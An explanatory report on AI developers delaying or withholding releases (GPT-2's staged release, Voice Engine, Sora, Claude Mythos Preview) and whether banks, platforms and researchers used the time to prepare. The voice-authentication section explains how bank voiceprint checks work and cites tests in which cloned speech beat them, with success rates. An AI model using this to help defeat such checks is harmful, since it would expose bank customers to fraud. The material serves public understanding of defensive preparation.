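# Release delays and withheld AI features: did society use the time to prepare?

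## What is a release delay supposed to give society?

AI developers sometimes announce a system and then hold it back, saying that other people need time to prepare for it. The best-known early case is GPT-2, a program that continues whatever text a user gives it. OpenAI, the American company that later made ChatGPT, announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but published only a much smaller version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that such systems could be used to write misleading news articles, impersonate people, and automate abusive posts, spam and phishing (messages that trick people into revealing passwords and other secrets). The company hoped that holding back the full model would give researchers more time to discuss what such systems meant. In May it added that people should have time to assess each version and the effects of releasing it. *On the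 Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford survey of large AI models, describes the hope more broadly, as time to test for bias, to prepare for misuse, and "for society to adapt".

OpenAI and its rival Anthropic have since held back other systems and findings. The main cases are:

- February 2019: GPT-2. OpenAI released it in four sizes over nine months, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).
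- February 2024: Sora, a video generator. OpenAI showed it in February and opened it to paying customers on 9 December, with the announcement OpenAI's *Sora is here* (2024).
- March 2024: Voice Engine, which imitates a speaker from one 15-second recording. In OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), the company chose to "preview but not widely release" it.
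- April 2026: Claude Mythos Preview, a model with an unusual ability to find and exploit flaws in software. Under the programme described in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), only selected organisations could use it.
- December 2026: weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that unreleased models had helped researchers at both companies find them, and kept the details back.

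A *release delay* is the time between a developer announcing a system and making it generally available. Sora's lasted about ten months. GPT-2's was a *staged release*, in which a developer publishes a system in steps, by model size or user group, with pauses between them. The pauses are meant to allow time for work that lowers the risk, such as watching for malicious users and studying possible harms. They have no standard length, and *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* says that substantial research of this kind takes weeks, months and sometimes years.

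Voice Engine and the early Sora were *limited previews*, meaning anyone could see what the system produced but only selected users could operate it. An ability that a developer leaves out of a released system is a *withheld feature*. Two months after restricting Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to everyone. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the company's chatbot hands questions about cybersecurity and biology to a different model. The cryptography case doesn't fit any of these terms neatly because there was no product to hold back. The two companies withheld knowledge of their methods and the exact weaknesses.

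Developers have two reasons for waiting, and only one of them depends on anybody else. When Anthropic first previewed its Mythos-class models, it made wider access conditional on building sufficient safeguards of its own, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) recalled. A delay for that purpose can succeed even if no bank or software maker does anything. The other reason is that people outside the company have work to do before the capability spreads, and here success depends on whether they do it. (OpenAI has also used the phrase "give society time" for the opposite step, the release of Sora, on the theory of *iterative deployment*: releasing successive systems early so that society learns from using them.)

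### Why a restriction runs out

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued that withholding dangerous AI systems cannot work for long. She accepts most of the case for strict control, agreeing that AI is getting better at programming and science, that those skills could help someone attack a power grid or make a pathogen, that some people will try, and that present defences would not reliably stop them. But she rejects the conclusion that the only answer is to keep such models out of general circulation indefinitely. She attributes that conclusion to a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed tracking advanced chips, guarding trained models against theft and building in safeguards against misuse.

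Toner's objection is about cost. Training the world's best model keeps getting more expensive, so a government that wants to watch the *frontier*, the most advanced AI at any given moment, has only a few very large projects to watch. But the price of reaching any *fixed* level of capability falls steeply once somebody has reached it. The ability to help a novice break into a power grid, for example, may need a world-class computing cluster at first but, by Toner's estimate, often runs on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. She compares this with an imaginary world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking, until inspectors would have to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land. Controls on a fixed capability have to become more intrusive each year while becoming less effective.

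Language models have become cheaper to train. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. These figures are for general text models and do not prove that hacking or biological skills become cheap on the same schedule, but the causes, better algorithms and chips, are common to all of them.

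Toner argues that society still has an *adaptation buffer*, the time between when people know a capability is coming and when it is widely available from anyone. During the buffer, defenders know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do. She proposes lengthening it with limited restrictions, which delay a capability's spread, and better forecasting, which gives earlier warning. She considers the current practice of keeping the newest models private a useful restriction. Her example of forecasting is the trials companies run to measure how much their models help people make biological weapons. When OpenAI reported that its models were close to helping novices create known pathogens, Toner concluded that the buffer for that threat had already begun.

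One reply is that the frontier still matters, because defenders can use the newest model against attackers who have only last year's. Toner grants that this will sometimes work and includes it as one part of preparation. That limited role seems right, since a better defensive tool protects only the organisations that install it, and much of what she suggests involves no AI: stockpiles of protective equipment, plans for recovery after a large cyberattack, and training for the operators of power and water systems. She also acknowledges that a buffer may prove too short, because several new threats could arrive together, or a new technique could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking. Her argument covers only misuse by people, so it offers little reassurance to someone whose main worry is an AI system escaping human control.

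### What other people can do with the time

*Societal adaptation* means changes outside the AI system that reduce the harm a given capability does once it is widely available. Bernardi et al. sort these changes by where they act on the path from a capability to the harm it causes.

 A developer builds the capability, it spreads to users, somebody uses it harmfully, a first harm follows, and wider damage follows from that. A release delay acts on the spread. Bernardi and colleagues therefore class staged release with controls on the technology, and keep the word adaptation for measures at the three later points:

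- *Avoidance* makes the harmful use harder or more costly to attempt. Against phishing, a company can make the names and contact details of its staff harder to collect.
- *Defence* accepts that the attempt will happen and lowers its chance of success. The same company can train staff to recognise the messages and install software that warns of them.
- *Remedy* accepts that the attempt has succeeded and limits the damage. The company can seed its servers with false documents, so that a thief cannot tell which of the stolen files are real.

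Most of the measures that matter in the main cases are forms of defence. In March 2024 OpenAI urged banks to phase out *voice authentication*, which confirms a caller's identity by comparing the voice with a stored voiceprint. Once a bank does this, a cloned voice no longer opens an account, although people can still clone voices. *Provenance metadata* is signed information attached to a file that records how it was made. OpenAI attached one kind, under a standard called C2PA, to every Sora video so that a viewer or a website could trace the video's origin. In software, a *vulnerability* is a flaw that an attacker could exploit, and a *patch* is a change that repairs it. People who find vulnerabilities usually practise *coordinated disclosure*, a small release delay in which they tell the software's maker privately and publish after an agreed period.

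Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle of three steps: society identifies and assesses a risk, finds and compares possible responses, then carries out the best of them and measures whether they worked. They call the capacity to keep this cycle going *resilience*. An early warning from a developer helps most with the first step. The Voice Engine announcement also helped somewhat with the second by listing four responses: ending voice authentication, protecting people's voices in law or policy, educating the public, and tracing the origin of recordings and videos. Carrying them out was up to banks, legislators, schools and technology companies, none of which OpenAI controls. Society can stall at this last step for a long time, as it did with smoking, where Bernardi and colleagues note that decades passed between wide understanding of the danger and measures to reduce it.

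Preparation can change whether a release is acceptable. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ties the risk a society can absorb to its resilience, so the same model can be too dangerous to release in one year and tolerable in another. This matters most for *open-weight models*, because their developers cannot take them back after release. Anyone can download the trained parameters of such a model and run it without the developer's controls.

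### The developer's delay and the buffer

The release delay and the adaptation buffer are easy to confuse, but they can differ by years. A developer decides when its own delay ends, but the buffer lasts only until anyone offers the public a *comparable system*, meaning a system from any source that can do roughly what the withheld one does.

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019, it acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model and publish the result. When it released the second-smallest version that May, one reason it gave was that many others could already train something similar. A buffer can also end by accident. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as an online service before publishing the model itself, and the model leaked 12 days later.

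The time to prepare also starts at different points in different cases. OpenAI had developed Voice Engine by late 2022 but announced it in March 2024. For about fifteen months, banks could learn about cloned voices from other companies' products or from fraud, but not from a warning by OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about the cryptographic weaknesses first, and have declined to publish exactly when they found them. The government could therefore start preparing before everyone else, but outsiders cannot say by how much.

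Once a comparable system is available, further withholding achieves much less. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use the term *marginal risk* for the risk a release adds to that already posed by existing models and other technologies. A model released after a comparable one may add little marginal risk. They also warn against relying too heavily on this measure, because a series of releases can each add an acceptable amount of risk and together add a great deal.

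Developers themselves have doubted that the buffer is long enough. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, it wrote that defending the world's computer systems might take years, while AI capabilities would probably advance substantially within months. In June, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it expected many other developers to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months, and that they might release them without safeguards. If both estimates are right, no delay by Anthropic alone could have been long enough to finish the work, though it could affect how much of it was done.

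How much preparation gets done during a delay depends on how fast organisations act as well as how long the delay lasts. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that no organisation is protected on the day of the announcement, and that each month a fixed share *r* of those still exposed protect themselves. After *t* months, the protected share is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*t*.

| Share of exposed organisations that protect themselves each month | Protected after 6 months | Protected after 12 months |
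|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11% | 22% |
| 3% | 17% | 31% |
| 10% | 47% | 72% |

In every row, a six-month buffer postpones the attacks by six months, which has some value. But at 2% a month, 89% of the targets are still exposed when the attacks begin, compared with 53% at 10% a month. Doubling the buffer at the slower pace raises protection from 11% to 22%. At that pace, it would take about 31 months to reach the 47% that the faster pace achieves in six.

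Real organisations vary more than the calculation assumes. Well-staffed ones tend to act first, and some matter far more than others. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the partners it added in June, a major attack on that partner could affect more than 100 million people. One repair at such an organisation may therefore protect more people than thousands of repairs elsewhere. The calculation still shows why the length of a delay is, on its own, a poor measure of its value.

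### How to tell whether anyone used the time

Three questions apply to every case:

1. Did organisations take protective action in time, before a comparable system was available?
2. Did the developer's warning, or the delay, cause them to take it?
3. Did the action reduce exposure?

Timing is the easiest to check, provided the deadline is the date any company first released a comparable tool. A video platform that began labelling AI videos in November 2024 would have started a month before Sora's release, but it would still have been late if another company had been selling a generator of similar quality since the summer.

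Measuring society's exposure takes more than counting announcements. By early June 2026 the Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, and Anthropic wrote that the bottleneck had moved to verifying, disclosing and patching them. Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until the software's developer writes a patch and they install it. Similarly, provenance metadata helps viewers only if websites keep and display it. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how well most protective measures work against AI-related harms, although some, such as procedures for responding to cyberattacks, are mature in other settings.

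Cause is the hardest to establish, because nobody can observe the same months without the warning. In the illustration, suppose that 2% of exposed organisations would have protected themselves each month anyway, because of ordinary fraud or plans made years before, and that the warning raised this to 3%. After six months, 17% have protection, but 11% would have had it without the warning. Crediting the warning with the full 17% therefore overstates its effect about threefold.

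In the Voice Engine case, a ban that came before OpenAI's warning about cloned voices could easily be mistaken, a few years later, for part of the response to it. The US Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone services, made AI-generated voices in automated calls illegal in February 2024. OpenAI published its preview of Voice Engine on 29 March, and Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine* mentioned the ban in reporting the preview.

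The order of events can rule out a cause in this way, but it cannot prove one. An organisation that acts after a warning may have been about to act already, and it may mention or omit the warning for its own convenience. Better evidence would be a plan that changed after the announcement, a measure aimed at the specific danger the developer described, or a difference between organisations that had early access and similar ones that did not. Project Glasswing comes closest to allowing that last comparison, but Anthropic chose the partners partly for their importance and required them to meet its security standards, so many of them would probably have moved faster than others even without Anthropic's help.

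The benefit of the warning should also be counted separately from the benefit of the delay. OpenAI could have published its advice on voice authentication and released Voice Engine on the same day, and a bank would have learnt just as much. The delay helps only if the bank acts during it, and only while criminals cannot get an equally good voice cloner elsewhere.

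## What did the nine months of GPT-2's staged release produce?

OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to predict the next word, using 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. The full model has 1.5 billion *parameters*, the adjustable numbers that training sets, more than ten times as many as the company's previous model. It could stay coherent for several paragraphs, but its quality varied. OpenAI judged about half of its samples reasonable on familiar subjects such as Brexit, but the model could do badly on technical ones, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. OpenAI feared that people could use it to produce fake news and spam, partly because it was easy to steer. For example, after training GPT-2 a little further on Amazon reviews, a step called *fine-tuning*, OpenAI could make it write new reviews with a chosen star rating.

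In February 2019, OpenAI released the small version of GPT-2 with a paper and some code for generating text. It withheld the full model, the training data and the training code, and gave no schedule for releasing them. The company called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it again in six months. It did not adopt a staged release until May, when it decided to publish larger versions one at a time and give selected researchers the unreleased ones in the meantime. To choose the size for that month's release, it considered how easily people could get coherent text out of each version, how much demand there was for good uses, what misuse it could see, and how soon somebody else might publish an equivalent.

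| Date in 2019 | Parameters in the version released | Published with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A report on the first six months and a standard legal agreement for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A much better detector |

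### What the research partners found

By August four research organisations were studying the full model under agreements with OpenAI. A group at the University of Oregon was building tests for bias, and one at the University of Texas at Austin was studying how well detectors work after someone fine-tunes the model. The work most directly related to misuse came from Cornell University and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, which has a centre for research on terrorism and extremism.

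Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell tested whether readers believed GPT-2's news articles. In one group, 72% judged them credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked which of GPT-2's samples to show, which favored the model, but OpenAI explained that this was meant to imitate how a disinformation team would work.

The Cornell researchers then compared the versions. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the staged release, they surveyed 200 people for each model and calculated a credibility score out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. In its final post, OpenAI cited the small increase between them as a reason for releasing the full model.

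That is a sensible way to use such a result, since the public already had the 774-million version and the question was how much the next one would add. But the scores would have been most useful before August, because the large gain in credibility was between 355 and 774 million parameters, and OpenAI released the 774-million version that month, before publishing them. The survey also covered only part of the original fear. It measured whether readers would believe an article, but much of what worried OpenAI in February was the automated production of abuse, spam and phishing in large volumes. Someone sending messages in bulk may care more about cost and reliability than about a fifth of a point of credibility.

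The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on writing from four ideological positions (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism), and the resulting models produced synthetic propaganda for each. Automatic detectors did poorly on this text, but the researchers thought a detector could still give an expert reasonable grounds to suspect that someone was generating text by machine. The study showed that an extremist group could use GPT-2 this way, which had been a guess in February, but it could not show that any group wanted to.

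The staged release produced limited, mostly reassuring evidence about misuse. OpenAI monitored for misuse throughout and found some people discussing GPT-2 as a tool for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. It also found people using the released versions to complete computer code, correct grammar and answer medical questions. The company acknowledged that it could not detect every threat. A capable intelligence service, for example, would be unlikely to discuss its plans where OpenAI could read them.

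### Why 95% was too low

The nine months produced their most measurable results in detecting machine-written text. Reliable detection would be the obvious defence if such text is going to circulate.

OpenAI's first detector, a simple statistical classifier, identified text from the smallest GPT-2 with 88% accuracy but text from the largest with only 74%, where guessing would score 50% on an even mix of human and machine writing. So the output of the versions OpenAI was still withholding was the hardest to detect. Researchers outside the partnerships developed GLTR, a tool that marks each word in a passage according to the probability a language model assigns it. People tend to choose unlikely words more often than the models did, and seeing this marked raised readers' detection rate from 54% to 72%.

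The best result came from fine-tuning RoBERTa, a Facebook language model, to distinguish GPT-2's writing from the web pages OpenAI had used to train GPT-2. This detector caught about 95% of the full model's output. OpenAI published it on 5 November but said it was too inaccurate to use alone. In August, the company had said that a working system would probably need to be between 99.9% and 99.99% accurate.

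The demand looks extravagant until one counts the false alarms. Suppose that a website receives 10,000 posts, of which machines wrote 100, and that a detector is equally accurate on both kinds. (The numbers are invented, apart from the accuracies.)

| Accuracy | Machine posts caught | Human posts wrongly flagged | Share of flagged posts that machines wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
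| 99.9% | about 100 | about 10 | 91% |
| 99.99% | about 100 | about 1 | 99% |

At 95% accuracy, five out of every six accusations would be false. A website might tolerate that error rate if flagged posts only went to a human moderator, but not if they were deleted. The errors would be a bigger problem for a school, because each flag means accusing a named pupil of cheating. OpenAI therefore recommended combining detectors with human judgement, information about where a text came from, and public education.

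The detector's 95% accuracy was also measured under favourable conditions, since its makers knew which model they were looking for. Accuracy depended heavily on the settings used to generate the text, and fine-tuning the model, as the Middlebury researchers had done, lowered it further. Publishing the detector helped other researchers but also let evaders practise against it. OpenAI expected detection to get harder as models grew.

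### The Brown University replication

OpenAI's delay evidently affected what other laboratories published. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and for a while most organisations able to publish a similar model chose not to. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, declined to release a large version. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington built a comparable news-writing model, Grover, to study detection, and held back its larger versions. When the Israeli company AI21 Labs released its own text generator, it published only a 345-million-parameter version and pointed out that this matched the sizes of Grover and GPT-2 already available.

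Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, announced that he had replicated the full model and would release it in defiance of OpenAI. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. In an *Addendum* to his account, he admitted that his tests were faulty and that he had taken his samples from a half-trained version. He established with OpenAI's help that his model was weaker than GPT-2. An announcement that somebody has matched a withheld system is therefore poor evidence that a comparable system exists.

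The replication that did reach the public came later in August, from two master's students at Brown University with no previous experience of language modelling. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues described how they adapted Grover's published code, collected web pages that Reddit users had recommended, as OpenAI had done, and trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They estimated that the cloud computing cost about $50,000, and Google supplied it through a research programme. They published the model because, they said, OpenAI's strategy assumed that GPT-2 was hard to reproduce, and they had shown that it wasn't. They also argued that large language models were the best available way to detect machine-written text, so defenders needed one.

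The Brown group reported that their replica had similar *perplexities* to the original GPT-2 on most of the datasets they tried. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word of a real text, so similar scores mean that the two models had learnt roughly equally well. It does not measure how convincing readers find a fake news story. The match was not exact. OpenAI had published few details of how it cleaned its data, and the students had to make their own choices after several failed attempts to reach its researchers. Still, anyone who wanted a model of GPT-2's full size could download one about six months into the staged release.

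The Brown group's second reason has some merit. Cohen told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. OpenAI's own results partly support him, because training a detector on a larger model's output made it more accurate and more robust. But since May, OpenAI had already let anyone download about 250,000 samples from each size of GPT-2, including the unreleased ones, and build a detector from those. Without the model, outsiders still could not fine-tune it or vary its settings, which someone trying to evade detection would do.

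Brown University's *AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* lists RoBERTa among the models developed with the students' collection of web pages, a copy of the data that OpenAI had declined to publish. OpenAI built its best detector on RoBERTa, so the copied data indirectly helped produce the most accurate defence to come out of the delay.

After August, the delay offered little further protection. In November, OpenAI acknowledged that others had released larger language models in the meantime, and said it had continued the staged release to give the field a complete example of one. The last two months should therefore be judged as a demonstration, which may have been worthwhile, rather than as a way to keep a dangerous tool out of circulation.

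### The charge of hype

People began arguing at once over whether OpenAI needed to withhold the model. On 15 February, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described the reaction of academic language researchers as largely negative. They complained that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract the press. VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society* reported that François Chollet, who created the widely used programming library Keras, was among those who called the partial release an irresponsible publicity stunt. OpenAI added to the criticism by giving journalists early access under an embargo. In a complaint reprinted in The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator*, the language researcher Matt Gardner said "Yes, they intentionally blew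 it up" and protested that no researcher he knew of had seen the large model.

Others objected on the merits. Sam Bowman of New York University told Axios in *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019) that the decision slowed research without any real long-term gain in safety. Anima Anandkumar, then head of machine learning research at the chipmaker Nvidia, thought the dangers were still far off and that it was too early to withhold any research. OpenAI's researchers agreed that GPT-2 was a scaled-up version of earlier work and that somebody else could probably replicate it fairly cheaply, but they concluded that if a copy was coming anyway, people needed to hear about it now.

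Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now chief executive of Anthropic, defended the company by arguing that the designers of Twitter and Facebook had not stopped to consider what their products might do to democracy. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, told critics that the company wanted to work out better ways of making such decisions, including who should assess a risk and how. By August he was arguing that if AI researchers ever built something truly dangerous, they would need past examples of careful handling to learn from. He said there were none, so OpenAI was creating one.

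This defence makes the staged release look better than the original warning did, but anyone who relies on it concedes a good deal, because a rehearsal can be useful even with a harmless model. Several observers took roughly that view. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought staging had not been much use for a model so easy to copy, but that it might set a precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute and had staged the release of Grover, praised the intention but questioned the publicity. CSET recalled that many machine learning researchers were critical, while people in AI policy were largely favourable even though they did not think GPT-2 especially risky.

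Outsiders cannot determine OpenAI's motives, which could have included both publicity and caution. Its claim about danger is easier to check. Nine months of monitoring turned up no misuse, even though anyone could download the smaller versions for most of that time. Anandkumar's judgement that the risks were not yet close fits this record better than OpenAI's February warning does. But the Cornell and Middlebury results show that the fears had some basis, since the model could write news that most readers believed and produce propaganda to order.

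### Action outside research

People who study language models did the main preparation in 2019, and there are few signs that anyone else acted. In June, OpenAI testified in the US Congress about synthetic media, which includes faked images, audio and video as well as text. The company's own timeline of the first six months lists only that hearing, model releases, papers and meetings about publication policy. It doesn't mention any platform changing its rules, school changing how it sets essays or legislature passing a law. This is weak evidence that no such changes happened, since a company's timeline of its own project could easily miss them.

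Part of the explanation may be what OpenAI asked for. In its February announcement, OpenAI said that the public would need to become more sceptical of what they read online, that governments should consider monitoring the effects of AI more systematically, and that politicians might want to consider penalties for misuse. None of these was a task that a particular organisation could complete by a particular date. When OpenAI warned about cloned voices five years later, it told banks to stop using a specific security check, but there was no equivalent for GPT-2. A social media company that took the GPT-2 warning seriously in March 2019 would have looked for a detector, and the best one available by November was, according to its makers, unfit to be used alone.

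The research was moderately timely. GLTR and the first Cornell results came out before the Brown students' model, but the 95% detector appeared more than two months after it. The evidence that the staged release helped produce this research is unusually good for a case of this kind, since the partners could study the full model only because OpenAI gave it to them. But the access mattered more than the delay. If OpenAI had released everything in February, the same groups and everyone else could have run the same studies. The delay added the possibility that a bad result would stop the release, which OpenAI said in August could happen, but no result did.

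The detectors could have reduced people's exposure to machine-written propaganda only if websites or schools had used them, and there is little sign of that in 2019. Any protection people had at the end of the year came mainly from the limits of the models and the apparent lack of interest among those who might have misused them.

### What lasted

The most direct legacy of the staged release was the debate over how to publish risky research. The Partnership on AI, which brings together companies and research groups, worked with OpenAI on publication norms, and its research director, Peter Eckersley, called the staged release a useful experiment. Researchers did not agree on firm norms that year, and staged release remained disputed, but the discussion continued. In 2021 *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposed improving on OpenAI's approach by having a neutral "staged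 release board" choose who gets early access. Normally the developer chooses, so an auditor who publishes something unflattering may fear losing access. GPT-2's four partners had no such protection, though nothing suggests that they softened their findings.

OpenAI itself adopted a stricter arrangement for GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model it announced in 2020. Early the next year, Wikipedia's article *GPT-2* recorded that outsiders could use GPT-3 only through an *API*, a connection that lets a customer's program send text to the model and get text back without holding a copy of the model. An API lets a cautious developer watch what customers do and cut them off, and it also lets a company charge for every use. It is hard to say how far the GPT-2 experience caused the change, since OpenAI had written in its charter, nearly a year before it announced GPT-2, that it expected safety and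 security concerns to reduce what it published.

The Brown students' substitute for the training data that OpenAI held back stayed in use longer than the model. By early 2023 it was the most downloaded of some 20,000 open datasets on Hugging Face's website, with about 1.2 million downloads in February alone. Gokaslan attributed its success to OpenAI never having released the original.

Detection proved less reliable than the 95% figure suggested. In January 2023, two months after launching ChatGPT, OpenAI released a new public classifier that had to handle text from many models instead of one. By OpenAI's own figures, it recognised 26% of machine-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. On the imaginary website with 10,000 posts, it would catch 26 machine-written posts and wrongly flag 891 human ones. OpenAI withdrew it in July, citing its low accuracy. By then, four years after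 OpenAI's warning, schools and publishers were facing the problem in earnest, and the company had no working tool to offer them.

Some people have since become very good at spotting generated text. In 2025 Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer asked people who often used chatbots for writing to judge 300 articles. The majority verdict of five such readers was wrong about only one article, a better record than most of the automatic detectors in the comparison. But these were selected readers judging the models of the time, and a website cannot have five of them check every post. They had also learnt the skill by using the systems, roughly as The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* had predicted in 2019. It argued that people would grow sceptical of generated text through familiarity, as they had with edited photographs. A reply in the same online magazine,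 *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, objected that fakes had never been so easy to make and that people had never depended so much on social media for the truth.

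## Did banks stop trusting voices while Voice Engine was withheld?

In March 2024 OpenAI asked banks to stop treating a caller's voice as proof of identity. Within weeks, one Irish bank announced that it would start accepting voices this way, and several large financial firms were still doing so in 2026. The risk to customers depends on what else these firms check before they move money, which most of them do not disclose.

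### Thirty-two months of Voice Engine

Voice Engine turns text into speech. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), the company trained it on recordings paired with transcripts, so that it learnt which sounds a speaker would probably make for given words. To imitate somebody new, the model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until the result is close to how the person in a 15-second sample would say the text. Nobody has to retrain the model for each speaker, so copying a voice takes little effort.

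OpenAI was selling part of this technology well before the preview. In September 2023 Voice Engine began reading ChatGPT's replies aloud, and in November OpenAI offered developers six preset voices, each copied from a short recording by a professional actor. It withheld the option to copy a voice from any recording the customer chose. OpenAI had been showing that option privately to senior policymakers in several countries since the summer of 2023, and late that year it began testing it with a few partners. One partner was a hospital group in Rhode Island, where a young patient had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour. Doctors gave her a version of her old voice, using audio from a video she had recorded for a school project.

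The Japan Times reported that OpenAI had planned to open the 29 March 2024 preview of Voice Engine to as many as 100 developers, who would apply for access, but limited it to about ten after hearing from policymakers, industry experts, educators and creative workers. Partners had to get the speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. OpenAI listed phasing out voice authentication first among its four requests to society, and repeated the list in June.

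A year later only a short list of partners could use the tool, as BGR noted. In December 2025 OpenAI widened access to a similar product, Custom Voices, for companies that want a recognisable voice for their brand. Only "eligible customers" could have it, after contacting OpenAI's sales staff (Salama, 2025, *Updates for developers building with voice*). The same condition applied in September 2026, when OpenAI launched its newest speech model for developers (OpenAI, 2026, *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*). Any developer can now create a voice from a written description, such as a calm adult with an American accent, but not from a recording.

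An approved customer must upload two recordings, one of the speaker reading a fixed consent sentence and one for the model to copy. OpenAI rejects the request if the voices do not match, so it is itself using voice comparison as a security check, though only for customers it has already approved. ChatGPT's ordinary users get a fixed set of voices, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes safeguards to stop the model imitating a real person.

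In 2026 OpenAI also bought Weights.gg, a small company whose users had shared voice imitations of Donald Trump and Bugs Bunny, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI quietly acquires AI voice cloning startup Weights.gg*. The Decoder's *OpenAI bought a voice cloning startup famous for celebrity imitations* reported that OpenAI had no plans to release a similar product. By December 2026 Voice Engine's release had been delayed for more than 32 months, over three times as long as GPT-2's or Sora's.

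### How a bank recognises a voice

Banks took up voice authentication in the 2010s because customers forget passwords and dislike security questions. HSBC announced voice and fingerprint identification for some 15 million British customers in 2016, as Zillman (2016), in *HSBC Wants Its Customers to Embrace ‘Biometric Banking’*, reported. The systems differ in detail, but most work in roughly this way:

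1. **Enrolment.** The bank first confirms the customer's identity by its usual questions. It then records the customer speaking, often repeating a set phrase. AIB's *What is Voice ID?*, from another Irish bank, gives the phrase as "My Voice is my Password".
2. **Voiceprint.** Software converts the recording into a list of numbers that describe the voice, and the bank stores the list. The brokerage firm Charles Schwab tells customers that its software checks hundreds of characteristics.
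3. **Similarity score.** On the next call, the software makes a new list from the caller's speech and calculates how close it is to the stored one.
4. **Threshold.** If the score is above a level that the bank has chosen, the caller passes.
5. **Liveness check.** Some systems also estimate whether the sound comes from a person speaking at that moment, or from a recording or a computer.

A higher threshold keeps out more impostors but also rejects more real customers, such as those with a cold or a bad line. At a bank that takes 11,000 calls a day, rejecting an extra 1% of genuine callers sends about 110 people a day back to the security questions.

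Cloning makes this trade-off harder. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a customer's own calls score between 70 and 95 out of 100, strangers rarely score above 50, and the bank sets its threshold at 65. The bank would then accept the customer and reject nearly all strangers. But a clone of the customer's voice might score 80. To reject it, the bank would have to raise the threshold above 80, and would then refuse many of the customer's own calls. The better the clone, the less any threshold helps, and the more the bank depends on the liveness check. Asking the caller to repeat random words works well against an old recording, but less well against software that will say whatever its user types.

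### What the tests found

The best-known tests come from journalists, and each has a sample of one. In 2017, a BBC reporter's non-identical twin got past the voiceprint check on the reporter's HSBC account by imitating his voice, without using AI. In February 2023, a Vice journalist used a cloned voice to get into his own account at Lloyds Bank, and a *Wall Street Journal* reporter soon did something similar at her bank. The cloned-voice tests prove that a clone can pass a real bank's check, but they don't measure how often one would.

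In *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication* (2023), Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner, computer scientists at the University of Waterloo in Canada, tested several systems with cloned speech altered to get past checks for a live speaker. Against the voice check that Amazon sold to call centres, a single four-second attempt succeeded about 10% of the time, and the rate rose above 40% within 30 seconds. Against some simpler systems, the success rate reached 99% after six attempts. Kassis and Hengartner are specialists, so an ordinary thief would probably have done worse in 2023. Speech generators and detectors have both improved a good deal since then.

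People do badly at the same task. In a 2025 study in *Scientific Reports*, Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid played listeners real and cloned voices. According to The Daily Upside, the listeners mistook a clone for the person it imitated about 80% of the time, and recognised an artificial voice as artificial only about 60% of the time. Random guessing would have scored 50%. This result matters most for people who answer calls, such as clerks and grandparents. It does not directly measure the danger to voiceprints, because software can pick up differences that people cannot hear.

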